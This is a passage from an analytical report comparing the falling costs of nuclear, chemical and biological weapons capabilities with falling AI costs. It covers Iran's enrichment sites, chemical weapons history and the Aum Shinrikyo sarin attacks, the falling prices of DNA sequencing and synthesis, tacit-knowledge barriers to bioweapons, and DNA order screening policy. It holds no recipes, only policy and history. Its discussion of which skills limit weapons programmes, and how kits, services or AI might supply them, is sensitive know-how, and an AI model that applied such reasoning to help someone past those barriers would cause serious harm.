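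Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA told its members it didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material.

Iran says it can't discuss the return of inspectors while the United States threatens to attack again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) also reports that Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The maximum reward equals Kemp's low estimate of the cost of an enrichment plant.

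The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, which export controls had not stopped. It also ended most of the inspections and may have strengthened the case within Iran for building a bomb. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate among the country's leaders and the public. According to Церковный (2026), in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, members of parliament had registered bills to leave the treaty by 23 November, and one member, Ebrahim Azizi, said deputies had the will to pass them. Parliament had not yet passed them. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and so far only North Korea has done so.

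## Chemical weapons: costs, programmes and possessors

Chemical weapons have been cheap by military standards since the First World War, and far more governments could afford an arsenal than ever had one. Cost may help explain why so few states have built nuclear weapons, but it can't explain much about which states have built chemical ones. By 2023, every government that had declared a stockpile under the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed it.

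### Cheap from the start

The first modern chemical weapons came from factories that already existed. Germany, which began large-scale gas warfare at Ypres in 1915, had the world's biggest dye industry, and the gas it released there was an ordinary industrial chemical. Nerve agents, the most lethal type, also came from civilian work. A German chemist discovered the first one in the 1930s while looking for new insecticides, according to Jonathan Tucker's history of these weapons, *War of Nerves* (2006). Unlike the Manhattan Project, armies therefore never had to build a whole new industry to make chemical weapons.

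The best-known public estimate comes from the Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), which put the cost of a chemical arsenal large enough to matter militarily at "tens of millions of dollars". In 2026 dollars that is between $50 million and $200 million, compared with $460 million for the minimal nuclear programme in the same report.

OTA's figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and OTA didn't break it down. It seems to assume that the country already has chemical engineers and suppliers, and it excludes the aircraft or missiles needed to deliver the weapons. Keeping the programme secret would cost extra. OTA also warned that converting a commercial plant was "feasible but not trivial", and noted that Iraq's sarin, a nerve agent, was of poor quality.

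The two figures are also for very different capabilities, so a cheap chemical arsenal isn't a cheap substitute for a nuclear bomb. Chemical weapons are much less lethal than nuclear ones, weight for weight, and OTA asked whether they should count as weapons of mass destruction at all.

Nobody can calculate a reliable rate of decline without similar estimates from other decades, but there is little reason to expect a steep one. Most of the equipment and many of the chemicals have civilian uses, so industry had already lowered their cost. The cost of enriching uranium had much further to fall, because at first only governments did it, and at enormous expense.

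Destroying chemical weapons has been much more expensive. The United States took more than 30 years to destroy its stockpile, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. The usual estimate of the cost is around $40 billion, but much of that was spent on doing the work safely, so it doesn't show what the weapons cost to make.

### From twenty suspects to no declared stockpiles

Most of the major powers used gas in the First World War, and it killed about 90,000 people. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and the main combatants of the Second World War all had stocks. The United States and the Soviet Union then built up by far the largest arsenals, while smaller countries began their own programmes. In 1989 William Webster, the director of the CIA, said that as many as 20 countries might be developing chemical weapons.

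In 1993, only the United States, Russia and Iraq admitted to having a chemical arsenal. OTA noted that counting only these countries would certainly undercount possessors, while counting every country able to start a programme would greatly overcount them. Public lists of suspected countries also differed more for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans developing, producing, possessing or using chemical weapons. Members must declare any they have and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Eight countries eventually declared stockpiles: Russia, the United States, Iraq, Albania, India, Libya, Syria and one that asked to stay anonymous, widely identified as South Korea. Russia and the United States held more than nine-tenths of the total.

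The United States destroyed its last chemical munition on 7 July 2023. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2023). The Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside it.

| Date | Countries | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | up to 20 | Possibly developing chemical weapons, according to the CIA's director |
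| 1993 | 3 | Admitted having an arsenal |
| 1997–2023 | 8 | Declared a stockpile under the treaty |
| July 2023 | 0 | Still had a declared stockpile |

These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first counts suspected possessors and the others only those that admitted having the weapons. The true number of possessors has almost certainly fallen, but not to zero. According to an agency report carried by SpaceWar in 2023, some states probably still have secret reserves. North Korea is the most obvious candidate, since South Korea's defence ministry has long said it holds thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons.

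### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. Its declared chemicals left the country in 2014 to be destroyed. But President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). They attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and Douma with chlorine in 2018.

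Investigators are still working through the older cases. In January 2026, OPCW (2026) published its findings on an attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016. According to EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine, which injured 35 named people and affected dozens more.

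The inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration for years but could do little about it until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government let the inspectors in. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that by May 2026 they had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, and the inspectors had information about more than 100 others. They had visited just over 20 places. Nineteen of the 26 problems they had raised with the declaration since 2014 were still unresolved.

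Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that anyone will ever produce a fully accurate declaration. He blames this partly on Israeli airstrikes, some of which hit known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Seventy-five undeclared cylinders also disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could deal with them.

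In July the OPCW restored the voting rights Syria had lost in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). The rest of the work may go more slowly because, according to Koblentz, the United States has stopped funding the search for chemical weapons and their destruction.

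### Poisonings and the war in Ukraine

Britain and its allies hold Russia responsible for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020, both with novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent. The Salisbury poison later killed a British woman, Dawn Sturgess. In February 2026 five European governments reported Russia to the OPCW over Navalny's death in prison in 2024 (Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (2026)). Russia denies the accusations.

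The evidence from the war in Ukraine concerns riot-control agents such as tear gas, which police may use but the treaty bans as a method of warfare. OPCW (2025) confirmed for the second time that grenades containing them had been found on the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region. A third visit also confirmed riot-control agents in Ukrainian samples, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. Ukraine says it has recorded more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian munitions, but this is one side's count. The OPCW's visits established what the samples contained but did not determine who had used the agents.

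Neither case needed a large stockpile. A government can destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agent in front of inspectors and still keep enough for an assassination, and no inspection system is likely to prevent that.

### What held governments back

Chemical weapons work poorly against an army that expects them. OTA found that masks, protective suits and timely warning can greatly reduce casualties, and that the weapons' effects depend on the weather. In some battles they might do no more damage than the same weight of ordinary explosives, even against unprotected people. They still have military uses, because troops fight less well in protective gear and lasting contamination can close off ground to both sides.

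Iraq's record fits this. Iraq caused some 50,000 Iranian casualties with chemical weapons in the 1980s war and also used them on its own Kurdish population. But in 1991 it didn't use them against the American-led coalition, whose troops had protective equipment and whose leading members had nuclear weapons. Most victims of chemical attacks since the First World War, including the Ethiopians and the Syrians, had little or no protection. The low military value of chemical weapons therefore helps explain why strong armies gave them up, but not why a dictator fighting a civil war would.

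Governments also agreed to rules, but these took a long time to become strict. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but allowed countries to keep them. Armies in Europe obeyed it through the Second World War, partly for fear of retaliation. OTA worried that Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran had weakened the taboo by showing other military planners that gas could be useful.

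Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention binds every member equally. A government that gives up its chemical weapons can expect neighbours in the treaty to do the same, but it has no such assurance about neighbours outside it. Three of the four countries that hadn't joined by 2023 (Egypt, Israel and North Korea) are in regions where governments have good reason to distrust one another.

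Inspectors are good at checking places they know about. OTA thought that samples taken inside a plant could reveal illegal production, but that finding the right plant would be hardest. In Syria, inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Assad's government declared, but they could find much of what it had hidden only after the government changed. Even so, inspections forced Assad to give up a large declared arsenal and hide the rest, which probably left him with fewer weapons.

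Trade controls are harder to apply to chemical weapons than to nuclear weapons. After Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s, several exporting countries formed the Australia Group to restrict sales of the relevant chemicals and equipment. But these goods also have civilian uses, and poor countries need many of them to develop. OTA expected the controls to weaken as industry spread. It still thought them worth having, because Iraq had to import much of the equipment for its weapons factories even though its industry was stronger than outsiders had realised.

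These influences are hard to separate, but low military value probably mattered most, because it meant that states lost little by accepting the ban. India and South Korea both gave up their chemical weapons despite having hostile neighbours. India was building nuclear weapons and South Korea had American protection, so neither depended on chemical weapons. If chemical weapons had been as useful as nuclear ones, a treaty requiring all its members to destroy them would have been much less likely to succeed.

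### Aum Shinrikyo

Military value matters less to terrorists, who can attack people without masks or warning. If a low price were enough, some group with money should have been able to kill on a large scale. The best test is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and assets that US Senate investigators put at more than $1 billion.

Aum began serious work on chemical weapons in 1993. A widely repeated estimate is that the programme employed about 80 people and cost around $30 million, or some $65 million in 2026 dollars. This cost is within the range OTA gave for a military arsenal. However, nobody has audited accounts for Aum, and the total may include buildings and equipment it barely used.

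In June 1994 the Aum cult attacked a neighbourhood in Matsumoto where judges in a case against it were living. Eight people died, one of them years later. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. A fourteenth victim died in 2020. Most of those who went to hospital had mild symptoms or none. Aum had spent as much as a small state's arsenal would cost, and killed a little over twenty people.

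*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) examines how this happened, drawing on interviews with imprisoned members. The cult knew enough chemistry to make small amounts of nerve agent, but it also spent heavily on a plant meant to produce tonnes of it, which never worked properly. It had repeated accidents. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, could start and fund ambitious projects at once, but few of his followers would tell him that a plan was bad. Hymans found much the same in failed nuclear programmes. Aum also never found an effective way to release the agent.

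The police disrupted Aum's sarin production even before they were investigating the cult for chemical weapons. On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that traces of sarin had been found near its compound. Aum destroyed most of its stock and started dismantling the plant. In March, expecting a police raid, it hurriedly made a new, impure batch for the Tokyo attack.

The low death toll is therefore only partly reassuring. Danzig and colleagues concluded that Aum's chemical programme was more capable than its attacks suggested, and a group under less pressure might have done much worse. Danzig also thought chemical weapons were a more realistic option for terrorists than biological ones. He said at the report's launch that growing bacteria takes hands-on experience, whereas properly trained chemists can work from written instructions (*Global Security Newswire's Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism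 Threat (2011)*). Even with properly trained chemists, Aum couldn't turn its money into a working factory.

The attack frightened governments, particularly the American one. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. More than thirty years after Tokyo, no terrorist group has killed people with chemical weapons on that scale. Islamic State came closest to having a state's resources. It held the Iraqi city of Mosul, with its university laboratories, for three years and used chlorine and mustard agent, but its guns and bombs killed far more people.

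## Biological weapons: the falling price of DNA work and the need for skill

Aum Shinrikyo spent years trying to make biological weapons before it turned to nerve gas, and it killed nobody with them. Since 2001 the cost of reading a human genome has fallen from about $95 million to a few hundred dollars, and no other technology connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons has become cheaper so quickly. If cheap tools were enough to spread a weapon, we would expect biological weapons to have spread.

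### Reading a genome

DNA stores genetic information as a long string of chemical units called bases, which come in four types. A human genome has about three billion bases, and reading their order is called sequencing. From 2001 to 2022, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funded.

The first human genome cost far more than any later one. According to Wetterstrand and LoTempio in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, its planners expected in 1985 to spend about $100 million, but governments and charities eventually approved a $3 billion project. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, advise against starting the cost curve from that total because it depends on which activities are counted, and the project also paid for work such as pilot studies on yeast, worms and fruit flies.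 NHGRI's consistent accounts begin in September 2001, just after the first draft genome.

| Period | Cost per genome | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.1 million | 1.5× | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,743 | 5.5× | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 1.2× | 4 years |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | 3.1× in one quarter | |
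| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 1.15× | 5 years |
| Whole series | $95.3 million to $525 | 1.8× | 14 months |

More than half of the fall in cost, on a logarithmic scale, came in the four years after October 2007, when the centres switched to a new generation of machines. Another new machine explains most of the drop in 2015. Between these two drops the cost of a genome barely moved, from $5,901 in April 2012 to $5,731 in October 2014. Almost no individual year had a fall close to the average of 1.8×. A forecaster who extrapolated the steep part of the curve from 2011 would have expected a genome to cost about a hundredth of a cent in 2022.

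The cost of sequencing a genome has fallen faster overall than the cost of computing, but sequencing gained its whole lead before late 2011. NHGRI's graph compares sequencing with Moore's Law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every two years. On that trend, a genome would still have cost $78,000 in May 2022. From late 2011 until then, the cost of a genome fell 15-fold, while Moore's Law would have cut it 38-fold.

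The capability also changed slightly in January 2008, when NHGRI's figures began to assume that a finished human genome already exists, so that a computer can line up the new fragments against it. Some of the saving therefore depends on the billions spent on the first genome, much as a distilled AI model depends on the stronger model it learned from. NHGRI counts labour, chemicals and equipment, but leaves out the cost of most of the analysis and of developing better methods.

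The official series ends at $525. Our World in Data's copy, *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023), has no figures after 2022 either, so sellers' prices are the only guide to later years. Ultima Genomics (2026), which makes sequencing machines, announced a "$60 genome" in October 2026. It had advertised $100 at its commercial launch and $80 a year later, according to The Scientist's *High-Throughput and Cost-Effective Sequencing Takes Center Stage*. The advertised price has fallen roughly 1.2× a year since the launch in early 2024, so the slow period seems to have continued.

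Ultima's $60 isn't comparable with NHGRI's $525. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* explains that the "$1,000 genome" referred only to the chemicals used up in sequencing, and Ultima's figure may well cover only those too. Members of the public pay much more, such as the $599 that Human Longevity (2026), a health company, charges for a clinical-grade genome.

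### Writing DNA

DNA synthesis means making DNA to order. A customer sends a supplier a sequence and receives the molecule by post. Carlson (2022), an analyst who has collected biotechnology prices since 2000, published a price series for whole genes and for the short strands that suppliers assemble into genes.

| Product | Period | Price per base | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
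| Whole genes | 2003–2006 | $4 to $1 | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Whole genes | 2006–2014 | $1 to $0.15 | 1.3× | 3 years |
| Whole genes | 2014–2017 | $0.15 to $0.02 | 2.0× | 12 months |
| Short strands | 1995–2006 | $0.75 to $0.10 | 1.2× | 4 years |
| Short strands | 2006–2017 | $0.10 to $0.05 | 1.07× | 11 years |

Genes became 200 times cheaper in 14 years, or about 1.5× a year, but the price of short strands only halved between 2006 and 2017. Carlson's later update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), suggests a reason for the difference. Suppliers can now make the strands in very small volumes instead of large ones, which probably explains much of the later drop in gene prices. Strands made in very small volumes supposedly cost between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base, a hundredfold range that reflects how poor the recent data are.

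The older data aren't very good either. Carlson got many of the numbers by telephoning people, and prices often don't reflect costs, since many suppliers have sold DNA at a loss. Most of the companies that once sold it no longer exist. Carlson therefore expects the price to rise now and then, when the remaining companies can't afford further losses or have fewer competitors.

Carlson also points out that demand for transistors keeps growing because better chips need more of them, whereas a biologist who has settled on a sequence needs, in principle, only one copy of it, however much of the final product it is used to make. This is bad for suppliers, and it also limits how much cheaper DNA can reduce the cost of a project. For example, a laboratory might order ten genes of 1,500 bases each and pay one scientist $150,000 to work on them for a year. The genes would have cost $60,000 in 2003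 and $300 in 2017, a 200-fold drop, but the total cost of the project would have fallen only by a factor of 1.4.

### The Soviet Union, Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo

Biological weapons already looked cheap in 1993, when the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million (about $23 million in 2026 dollars), which was below its estimate for a chemical one. The known biological programmes either cost far more than the office estimated or failed.

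The Soviet programme was by far the largest. It began in the late 1920s and expanded greatly in the 1970s behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By the usual estimate, about 60,000 people worked on it at its height. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, put its spending at close to $1 billion a year by around 1990, although outsiders have never been able to check this. The programme gave the Soviet armed forces weapons they considered usable, and factories that could make many more. There is no confirmed case of their use in war after 1945. The best-documented victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died in 1979 after an accidental release from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop.

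Iraq ran its main programme from 1985 to 1991 with at most a few hundred staff. The estimated cost was around $100 million, or some $250 million in today's money. That is about ten times the Office of Technology Assessment's figure, whether or not both are adjusted for inflation. In 1995 Iraq admitted to United Nations inspectors that it had filled about 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs. It had used none of these weapons, which outside specialists thought crude and which might not have worked well.

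Aum Shinrikyo's attempt lasted from about 1990 to 1995 and involved perhaps a dozen people with scientific training. The cult could have afforded a programme on Iraq's scale. Danzig and colleagues describe several attempts to release biological agents, all of which failed, and most people nearby noticed nothing.

Spending alone is a poor predictor of a biological weapons program's results. The Soviet Union spent many times more than Iraq and got much better weapons, but it also had decades of experience and thousands of specialists. Aum had plenty of money but little experience, and it produced no working biological weapon.

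### Skill that papers leave out

Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticises the common assumption that anyone with the right materials and publications can repeat an expert's work. Vogel interviewed scientists whose published experiments had alarmed American officials. Their results had depended on practical skills that particular laboratories had built up over years, and the papers left out much of this. Vogel finds the same mistaken assumption behind the American claim in 2003 that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Analysts had concentrated on the supposed equipment and given little thought to the people who would have had to make it work.

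Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the state programmes with Aum's to explain why some got further than others. In one of its best examples, the Soviet government moved some production to a new plant in Kazakhstan. It could send complete documentation from an existing site, but the new plant also needed experienced people from that site, and they took years to get the process working. A group starting from someone else's publications should find this much harder than the Soviet Union did.

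Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also emphasises organisation. Tacit knowledge spreads when people work side by side and discuss what went wrong, but a secret programme tends to keep them apart. Secrecy therefore makes staff less competent as well as making the programme more expensive. Fear of superiors does similar damage, as it did in failed nuclear programmes and in Aum's chemical programme. In Iraq, it gave scientists a strong reason to report success to Saddam Hussein even when their work was failing.

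### Skill as something to buy

Critics reply that tacit knowledge doesn't have to stay tacit. A company can build an expert's skill into a machine, sell it as a kit with instructions, or do the difficult step itself for a fee. In their review of the debate, *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), James Revill and Catherine Jefferson take the skill barrier seriously but warn against treating it as permanent.

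Sequencing is the best evidence for the view that DNA work now requires less skilled labor. The early genome projects needed thousands of specialists in molecular biology, genetics and computing, according to Wetterstrand and LoTempio. Carlson's 2025 update describes an Ultima machine that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year and takes only about an hour of hands-on work to start a run. Gene synthesis has changed similarly. In the 1990s, biologists often spent weeks obtaining a gene, and now they fill in an order form.

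However, automating these tasks was profitable because thousands of customers want them done in exactly the same way, and nobody sells kits for tasks that have no lawful customers. Some of the work in a weapons programme overlaps with ordinary biotechnology and has presumably become easier, but no industry has spent twenty years improving the parts specific to weapons. Judging by the fall in the price of a genome would therefore exaggerate how much easier the whole job has become.

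A large civilian experiment gives some idea of how much hired skill can achieve. In the *Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology*, whose results appeared in 2021, Timothy Errington and colleagues planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, and hired professional laboratories to do much of the work. None of the 193 was described fully enough in its paper for the team to design a repeat without asking the original scientists. The team finished 50. Missing skill isn't the whole explanation, because the team also lacked money, some of the original scientists were unhelpful, and some of the original findings may have been wrong. Still, much as Vogel would have predicted, competent people working openly with modern equipment often couldn't get started from the published text.

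The history of weapons programmes can't settle the dispute, because the Iraqi programme stopped in 1991, the Soviet one officially in 1992 and Aum's in 1995, all before NHGRI's series begins. These programmes show that skill was a serious barrier when biologists did most things by hand, but not whether it still is.

There have been very few cases since. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing a biological agent to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist with decades of experience in the field, who killed himself before he could be tried. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't prove where the material came from. If the FBI was right, the attack fits the tacit-knowledge argument well, since the attacker already had the skill and didn't need cheap new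 tools. Al-Qaeda started a small biological weapons effort in 1999, but the war in Afghanistan ended it before it produced a weapon.

No terrorist group is known to have killed people with a biological weapon since then. This is reassuring only if several groups tried. If two groups had made a serious attempt, each with a one-in-three chance of success, there would have been a 44% chance that both would fail. Terrorist groups may have lacked interest as much as skill, since guns and explosives are easier to get and more predictable.

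On balance, the need for tacit knowledge explains the past better than price does. Any government or rich cult could already afford a biological arsenal when reading a human genome still cost more than Iraq's whole programme, so the price of DNA did not stop Aum. But the need for tacit knowledge can shrink, and it clearly has for routine work. The argument is least certain for people who already have some training, because a kit or a service may supply the one skill they lack. Beginners lack many skills, and researchers have started running trials to see how many of them an AI system can supply.

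### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, which now include nearly every country, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Unlike the chemical and nuclear treaties, it has no inspectors. Members are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

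The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors and broke it on a vast scale for nearly twenty years. Western governments learned most of what they knew about the Soviet programme from defectors. Members negotiated an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose commercial secrets and still miss cheating. The second objection had some merit, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a biological weapons programme doesn't need a large, conspicuous plant like those that enrich uranium. But even weak inspections can force a cheating state to hide its work, as they did in Syria, and if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, hiding a programme makes it less competent.

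The complaints procedure has done little. Russia used it in October 2022 to accuse the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine, and only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The US State Department has concluded in recent reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. Both countries deny this. There are no inspectors to check such claims, so other countries have to decide whose intelligence services to believe.

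The treaty may still have mattered, but it is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from it, because low military value made the ban easier to keep, as with chemical weapons. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. Most other governments never showed much interest.

### Screening DNA orders

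A company that sells skilled work can question its buyers, which is the idea behind screening DNA orders. The supplier compares the requested sequence with DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is. Several large suppliers began doing this voluntarily in the 2000s.

In the United States, screening is moving from voluntary practice towards law. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that replaces a 2024 framework, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The rules also cover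 machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The main penalty is loss of funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. NTI regards this as a real improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. NIST will now test both suppliers and their software.

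Two bills in Congress would go further, but neither had passed by mid-November. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in January, and the House has its own bill. The Senate bill would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The large American suppliers have endorsed a law that covers the whole market, which makes sense because margins are thin and suppliers that pay for screening would otherwise be at a disadvantage to those that don't.

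The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on their own rules, according to Hopkins (2026) in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Hopkins suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Export controls on centrifuges offered no such incentive, since suppliers gained only their own government's approval by obeying them.

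The bankruptcies that Carlson describes may also help screening, because fewer suppliers are easier to supervise. Another steep fall in the cost of making DNA could bring in new suppliers and reverse this. The American policy is less secure than a law because a later president can revise it. NIST's part in it also depends on Congress providing the money.

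## The rates of decline side by side

The cost of a fixed AI capability has mostly fallen by a factor of 3 to 10 a year. The cost of reading DNA fell by a factor of 1.8 a year, and the price of enriching uranium by a factor of 1.03.

| What fell | Yearly fall | Period | Total fall | What the figure leaves out | Can people copy the finished thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training compute, pretraining only | 2.8× | 2012–2023 | over 10,000× | Post-training, cheaper chips, staff | Yes |
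| AI training compute, recent best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | mid-2020s | no single series | Cheaper chips, staff | Yes |
| Computing to match GPT-4 | about 4.6× | 2023–2026 | 200× | Experiments, staff | Yes |
| AI price per answer | 5× to 10× | 2024–2025 | 13× to 40× | Training the model | Yes, with the weights |
| Chips, per unit of performance | 1.5× | 2023–2025 | 3.3× | Power, buildings, networks | No |
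| DNA reading | 1.8× | 2001–2022 | 180,000× | Most analysis, developing new methods | Yes, as data |
| DNA making, whole genes | 1.5× | 2003–2017 | 200× | Scientists' time | Yes, in a laboratory |
| Enrichment, electricity used | 1.06× | 1945–2013 | 48× | Buying the centrifuges | No |
| Enrichment, price | 1.03× | 1968–2018 | 5× | The steep rise since 2018 | No |
| Whole nuclear programmes | 1.03× | 1967–1993 | 2.3× | Delivery, secrecy | No |
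| Chemical programmes | unknown | one estimate, 1993 | unknown | Delivery, secrecy | No |

The rate for nuclear programmes is the least reliable in the table, because it comes from only two official estimates, one by the United Nations in 1967 and one by OTA in 1993. This matters little, because the AI rates are so much faster. Even if the true cost in 1967 was ten times the UN's estimate, it fell by a factor of only 1.13 a year.

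The record for chips goes back much further than the table shows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5× a year for six decades, a total increase of tens of billions of times. The same paper puts the growth of "effective compute" at 10× a year, but that figure includes developers' growing budgets as well as better chips and methods, so it doesn't measure the fall in cost.

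### How long a thousand-fold fall takes

A thousand-fold fall in cost would bring a $100 million project down to $100,000. If the cost falls by a factor of *f* each year, this takes ln 1000 / ln *f* years.

| Yearly fall | What has fallen at about this rate | Years for a thousand-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03× | Price of enrichment, to 2018 | 234 |
| 1.06× | Electricity used in enrichment | 119 |
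| 1.3× | Chips, on an older estimate | 26 |
| 1.5× | Chips, on the latest estimate; whole genes | 17 |
| 1.8× | DNA reading | 12 |
| 3× | AI training compute, low estimate | 6.3 |
| 10× | AI training compute, best guess | 3 |
| 60× | AI training compute, highest estimate | 1.7 |

Barnett reports estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed AI capability falls by 3× to 60× a year. A thousandfold fall would take 6.3 years at the slowest rate and 1.7 years at the fastest. Both are shorter than the time many governments need to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force.

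At least one AI price has already fallen this far. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, it was the only model that could score 42 on the MMLU exam, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model with that score cost $0.06, according to a16z's *LLMflation*. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, but these are sellers' posted prices. A score of 42 isn't impressive, since guessing would get about 25. For a score of 83, which GPT-4 was the first to reach, the price fell 62-fold in under two years.

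The cost of reading DNA also fell more than a thousand-fold, but not steadily. It fell 12,000-fold in the ten years to October 2011 and only 15-fold in the next ten and a half years. At the rate since mid-2015, another thousand-fold fall would take about 50 years.

### An exam score and a bomb

It is usually fairer to compare the cost of an AI capability with the price of uranium enrichment or synthetic DNA than with the price of an arsenal. An AI model that scores well on a biology exam is at most one input to a weapon, as enriched uranium and synthetic DNA are.

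The gap between AI and biology is much smaller if the comparison is with reading DNA. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of reading a genome fell 5.5× a year, about as fast as the price of AI answers falls on the lower estimate. Using enrichment for the nuclear comparison changes almost nothing, because enrichment became cheaper about as slowly as whole nuclear programmes did.

The savings from a cheaper input depend on its share of the total cost. Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending. If an AI system had done all of its work for nothing, the project would have cost 4% less. An AI system might also have solved some engineering problems at Oak Ridge and Hanford, but somebody would still have had to build the plants. Expertise probably matters far more in a biological programme, where people with plenty of money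 have failed for lack of skill. A model that could really supply that skill would remove a bigger obstacle than the cost of the skill suggests.

Computer hacking doesn't fit this pattern. A model's output can itself be the attack, with nothing to manufacture, so the price of running the model is close to the price of the weapon. In the two comparisons by the UK's AI Security Institute, the price of the same security tasks fell 2.5-fold and 45-fold within five months, and there is no similar drop in the history of nuclear or chemical weapons.

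Tuning models for popular tests makes the fall in cost look steeper than it is. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that this should make people only slightly more sceptical of estimates that show a fast fall, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Physical costs and software

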